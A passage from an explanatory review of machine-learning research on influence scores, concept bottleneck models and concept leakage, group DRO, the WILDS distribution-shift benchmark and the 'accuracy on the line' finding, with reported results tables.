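Some of the apparent misses may be real influences, because "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested that idea by retraining, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing such indirect influential sentences reduced grammatical accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Misses on facts are harder to explain this way. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both.

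*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's training data. For now, the scores are best used to shortlist training examples, which researchers then have to check by retraining the model.

### Predicting concepts before the answer

Influence functions take a finished model as it is. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, changed the model itself. They resized one layer of an ordinary network so that it had one unit for each of a list of concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "wing color", and trained each unit to match its concept. The first part of the network, g, turns an image x into concepts. The second part, f, turns the concepts into an answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)) and f never receives the image. There are three ways to train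 the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the true concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. In use, f has to work with g's imperfect predictions instead.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adjust to g's mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together by minimizing the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ favors the label and lets the units drift away from their concepts.

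The group tried all three on knee x-rays and bird photographs. The x-ray models used ten concepts to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Their score is the root mean square error (RMSE), a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large errors. The bird models used 112 concepts to choose among 200 species, and their score is the share of wrong answers. Lower is better for both scores.

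| Model | X-rays (RMSE) | Birds | Birds with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.627 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.482 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.496 |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.482 |

On x-rays, using the concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the data. This task suited the method because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, even the joint model did slightly worse than the standard network.

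The last column comes from TravelingBirds, a dataset the group made to test reliance on a spurious correlation. They cut the birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. Robins might appear against the sky in training and on grass in the test. The concept models made fewer errors because species with different backgrounds share concepts such as black wings, so the background is a poor predictor of any one concept. These models still misclassified nearly half the birds. The group also warned that an arbitrary set of concepts does not necessarily make a model more robust.

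### Correcting the model's concepts

Test-time intervention means replacing a predicted concept with its true value and letting f recompute the answer. On x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the RMSE from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were corrected, because its f had learned from true concepts. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse with corrections, presumably because its units no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

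In these experiments, a program took the place of a radiologist. It looked up the correct values in the dataset, so it never made a mistake. The bird test was even easier because if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, the group recorded black wings for every crow. However, the program corrected a concept only if the relevant part of the bird was visible.

The method also needs concept labels for the training images, which are expensive where experts do not already record them. An intervention changes only the model's prediction, so it does not show what causes a disease. If swelling often accompanies arthritis, correcting the "swelling" unit can improve the diagnosis even though swelling does not cause arthritis.

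### Concept leakage

Concept units can pass f more information than the concepts it is meant to receive, because they normally output numbers rather than a yes or no. If two species both have black wings, for example, a network could output 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other, and f could use the difference to tell them apart. This problem, called concept leakage, makes the explanation "black wings" incomplete. It also means that a person who corrects the unit overwrites any extra information it carried.

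Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalize it for carrying other information. In principle, one unit could encode the whole image. To measure leakage, they left some relevant features out of the concept list and tested how much the units revealed about them. On bird images, the units removed 3.8% of the uncertainty about the missing features, the same as the internal values of an ordinary network. On MPI3D, a set of object images, the figures were 28.1% for the concept model and 35.0% for the ordinary network.

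One earlier repair passes only yes-or-no concept predictions to f. Another, the concept embedding model, gives each concept a richer representation to recover accuracy, but its leakage on MPI3D was 43.2%, even higher than the ordinary network's. Almudévar and colleagues instead added a penalty that makes each unit's value predictable from its concept alone. At full strength, it eliminated the measured leakage on MPI3D, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The listed concepts contain little information about the answer, so the original accuracy must have come largely from leaked information. On birds, the same penalty reduced accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% and did not remove all the leakage.

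Post-hoc concept models, which are meant to avoid the work of labeling the training data with concepts, have a related problem. They add a concept layer to a finished network and take the labels from another dataset or from a model that matches images with text. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed that such a model can reach competitive accuracy even when its "concepts" are random combinations of the network's internal values, because with enough of them the final layer can reconstruct the original information. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a unit labeled "yellow belly" detects yellow bellies.

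### Do concepts help people decide?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, replaced the simulated expert with 705 real participants and used models with only six concepts. In the first of two studies, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, either alone or with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. They were 76% accurate alone, 81% with the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts. Accuracy was still 83% when they could change the concepts, and the differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant.

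Concepts were more useful when the model was wrong. People who saw the concepts but could not change them correctly classified 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. This is closer to what Koh and colleagues had hoped for, since a doctor gains most from an explanation that reveals a mistake.

In the second study, people had to tell apart two species of sparrow. The task was unfamiliar, and its concepts were easier to check by eye. Across the two studies, concept models improved on an answer without concepts only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively changed them. Bogani and colleagues found signs that wrongly detected concepts reduced people's trust in the model.

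## Measurements on data from hospitals, cameras and other real settings

Correcting concepts by hand requires a person for every prediction. Liang's group also looked for training methods that would make a model robust without this help, and then for real data to test them on.

### Training for the worst-off group

Group DRO replaces the average loss, in which small groups count for little, with a maximum. Suppose the training data falls into m groups, group g makes up a share p_g of it, and L_g(θ) is the average loss on that group. The two methods then minimize different quantities:

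ERM: p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + … + p_mL_m(θ)

Group DRO: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_m(θ)

A model's loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of its losses on each group, so the worst it can be is the largest group loss. If the training losses carry over to new examples, a model whose largest group loss is low will do well whatever the proportions of the groups.

Large neural networks that do well on every group in their training data often do poorly on some of those groups in new data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using a dataset they called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Unlike the group's later TravelingBirds dataset, Waterbirds has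 only two labels and includes a few exceptions to the pattern. Of its 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land.

On Waterbirds, a network trained with ERM classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on the test set, but scored only 60.0% on the worst group. Once a network fits every training example, the average loss and the worst group's loss are both near zero, which leaves group DRO little to reduce. Group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9%. But it gained nothing on CelebA, where the network predicts hair color from photographs of celebrities and blond men are rare, and less than a point on MultiNLI, where the network judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

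The remedy was to prevent the network from fitting every training image. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large parameters from 0.0001 to 1.0, which forced the network to misclassify some training images. Errors in small groups add least to the average loss, which ERM minimizes, so its worst-group test accuracy dropped to 21.3%. Group DRO reached 84.6% with the same penalty. Adding a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, raised this accuracy to 90.5%. The term makes training concentrate on small groups, whose training loss is the least reliable guide to their test loss.

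Comparing 84.6% with 21.3% exaggerates group DRO's advantage, since nobody would choose that penalty for ERM. The worst-group accuracies below come from a search for good settings for each method, and they include results for a simpler alternative that samples equally from every group.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
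| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling accounts for most of the improvement on the two image datasets but fails on MultiNLI. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

It also requires a group label for every training example, although rough labels may do. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, and worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups. The Waterbirds results benefited from validation images, used to choose settings, that spread each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds, an advantage that a real application might lack.

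### Ten datasets with natural shifts

The group had created the correlation in Waterbirds, so it knew which one to guard against. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets whose distribution shifts arose naturally.

In the WILDS benchmark, each dataset is a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or users. In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from the training data. In subpopulation shift, the training data covers every test domain but in different proportions, and the usual score is the model's accuracy on the domain where it does worst. Four of the datasets combine both kinds of shift. In FMoW, for example, the test satellite images come from later years than the training images, and the score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

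A dataset had to meet three criteria. The shift between its training and test data had to cause a large drop in performance. The test had to resemble a real use of the model, which the group determined with experts in each field. Finally, the problem had to look solvable, so every training set covers several domains and records the domain of each example so that a method might learn what stays the same across them.

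The table gives the scores of models trained with ERM. The last column records whether both scores come from the same test data.

| Dataset | Task | What changes | Without shift | With shift | Same test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumors in tissue | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | No |
| RxRx1 | Identify a genetic treatment from cell images | New experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | Yes |
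| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict laboratory results for molecules | New molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 | No |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in field photos | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 | Yes |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst group instead of average | 92.2 | 56.0 | No |
| FMoW | Classify land use | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | Yes |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | New countries, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |
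| Amazon | Predict star ratings | New users, 10th percentile instead of average | 71.9 | 53.8 | No |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | No |

Most of the scores are accuracies, but PovertyMap's is a correlation, OGB-MolPCBA's is average precision and iWildCam's is macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones. Macro F1 on iWildCam fell more than plain accuracy, which went from 75.7% to 71.6%.

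### Measuring the drop fairly

Researchers usually measure a drop in performance by testing a model on held-out data from its training domains and then on data from new ones. The difference reflects both the change of domain and how hard the new domain is in itself. In GlobalWheat, models train on European fields and are tested on North American ones, and wheat heads are harder to find where they grow closer together. If the North American fields were denser, a model would do worse there even if it had trained only on North American fields.

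A fair comparison therefore holds the test data fixed and changes only the training data. Ideally, one model would train on the usual domains and the other on an equal amount of data from the test domains, but none of the ten datasets had enough test-domain data for that. As a compromise, Koh and colleagues trained the second model on a mixture of data from the usual and test domains for RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap. The resulting drop in performance can be larger or smaller than the one the usual method gives. On RxRx1, the usual method gives a drop of 6 points and the fairer one gives 9.9.

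The other six datasets do not meet this standard in the main results. The problem is probably small for iWildCam and Py150, because the group randomly assigned cameras and code repositories to training and test sets. But it still found large differences between cameras and recommended a stricter check.

On Camelyon17, the official accuracy is 93.2% on held-out images from the three training hospitals and 70.3% on images from a new one. Koh and colleagues separately checked whether the new hospital's images were too hard to classify. When they moved one of its ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the images were evidently not too hard. The model had only one slide from that hospital to learn from, so 82.9% is probably still below what it could reach without a shift.

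The drop is less typical than it looks, because the group picked the test hospital for having the most visually distinctive images. The same models scored 84.9% at the remaining hospital, partly because the group used it to choose settings and kept the versions that did best there. Results at the test hospital also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A rerun in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with 96.6% at the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

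### Training methods against ordinary training

Koh and colleagues then tried three methods meant to improve on ERM: group DRO, CORAL and IRM. CORAL penalizes a network if its internal values have different means and covariances in different domains, and IRM penalizes it if the best final classifier differs from domain to domain. None of the three generally did better than ERM. On Camelyon17, CORAL scored 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and group DRO 68.4%, all below ERM's 70.3%. On iWildCam, CORAL scored about two points higher than ERM, while IRM scored lower, at 15.1.

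CivilComments was the exception. It consists of comments on news articles, and models tend to mistake the mention of some identities for toxicity. Models are scored on 16 groups, made up of the toxic and the non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. ERM scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group. Group DRO raised the worst-group score to 70.0%, which closed about 39% of the gap to ERM's average.

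That percentage is based on the assumption that the worst group could have reached 92.2%, but nobody knows whether it could. The lowest of 16 accuracies will nearly always be below the average, and people may disagree more about toxicity in comments about some identities than about others. Training on one group alone would help to show what accuracy is possible for it, but there is too little data. For instance, comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training set. The average also changes with the training method, and fell to 89.9% under group DRO.

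Most of the improvement seen with group DRO comes from balancing the labels. Toxic comments are a minority in the data, and sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally, without using the identities, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. Group DRO scored 0.8 points higher, which is within the variation between runs.

### The shifts that WILDS left out

WILDS cannot tell anyone how often real shifts do harm, because a dataset without a marked drop did not qualify. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since a method cannot close a gap that isn't there, but it means that the ten drops are not a fair sample. Koh and colleagues describe several candidates that they rejected:

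- On the driving dataset BDD100K, models that list the kinds of object in a picture did about equally well in new places, weather and times of day. Other researchers had found drops on the same data in harder tasks, such as locating the objects.
- Yelp reviews, and several other ways of splitting the Amazon reviews, produced mostly modest drops.
- Records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy showed large differences between racial groups and places in how well a model could predict whether a pedestrian had a weapon. Training on the worst-off groups did not reduce the differences, so the shift was not the cause. The group suspected noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing.
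- ENCODE, which concerns where proteins bind to DNA, did show a gap for new cell types. But the group could not train a model that worked for all cell types at once, even without a shift.

### Adding unlabeled data

Hospitals and satellites produce far more images than experts can label. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets, often from the test domains. They kept the labeled data and the scoring the same, so older results remain comparable, according to the WILDS website.

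Most methods that use unlabeled data still did not beat ERM. The clear gains were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On Camelyon17, data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, had already raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. Some of these alterations change the colors to imitate the different tissue stains that hospitals use. SwAV, which first learns from the unlabeled images by grouping similar ones, raised accuracy to 91.4%. Data augmentation, which needs no unlabeled data, therefore accounted for more than half of the total improvement.

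Noisy Student, which labels the extra images with its own predictions and trains on them, was the best method on FMoW. It raised worst-region accuracy from 34.8% to 37.8%. ERM reached 58.7% when given the true labels for those images, so the images contained far more useful information than any method extracted.

Success on artificial shifts did not reliably predict these results. FixMatch, another method that learns from its own predictions, performed very well when Sagawa and colleagues tested it on a standard shift from photographs to sketches, but on Camelyon17 it scored 71.0%, eleven points below ERM with the same augmentation. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits WILDS with finding that large gaps remain on natural shifts even for methods that excel on synthetic ones.

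### Accuracy with and without a shift

Even if special methods rarely improve accuracy under a shift, better ordinary models might. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues, including Liang and three of his students, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy under a shift against its accuracy without one. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once the team rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. On FMoW the line explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data moved it along the line but not off it.

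The line means that the better of two models on the standard test will usually be the better one after the shift as well. The shift can still be harmful, because accuracy under it can be far lower for all the models.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the inputs form two round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centered at μ and −μ with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let a shift move the centers to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and multiply the spread by γ. For the accuracies before and after,

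Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + βθ·Δ/(γσ).

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to θ, so the last term shrinks roughly as 1/√d, leaving a straight line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.5, a model with 97.7% accuracy falls to 84.1%, and one with 84.1% falls to 69.1%.

The derivation fails if Δ depends on θ, as it does when an attacker who knows the model chooses the shift. The linear relationship can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds rather than just their position and size.

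Camelyon17 is the main exception among the real datasets. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread without removing it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the usual relationship holds for its own patients. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) suggests predicting accuracy under the shift from how often different models agree, which takes less work than labeling new data.

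### Large pretrained models and recent criticism

Pretraining on other data can also move a model off the line, because that data may contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, did better both with and without a shift. On FMoW they stayed on the same line as other models, but on iWildCam they followed a different one. The team guesses that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

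Many of the WILDS models had been pretrained on ImageNet or started from the language model BERT, and still did much worse after the shift. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned from a far broader set of images and captions on the internet. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP also had consistently low scores on iWildCam and FMoW without further training. Fine-tuning on the task improved them substantially. One of the methods compared uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal values into features that are easier to interpret. It had the highest score under the shift on iWildCam and the highest worst-group accuracy on FMoW.

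According to studies cited in *WildIng* (2026), fine-tuning can make CLIP generalize less well and rely more on spurious correlations. The paper's own model for wildlife cameras adds text descriptions to the images, because a description of an animal should stay the same from one region to another. This reduced the drop in performance when the model was used in a new region.

Some recent critics think the usual tests of domain generalization have become too easy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that CLIP already does well on standard benchmarks without training for them, possibly because its pretraining data included similar or identical images. CLIP's low scores on iWildCam and FMoW, two of the datasets in WILDS, suggest that this objection applies less to WILDS.

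*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) objects that benchmarks for spurious correlations, including CivilComments, cover a narrow task and tell researchers in advance which groups matter. The second criticism does apply, since someone deploying a general-purpose model seldom has a list of those groups. On the paper's own test, which covers spurious correlations in more general settings, the best large vision-language model scored 37.9%.
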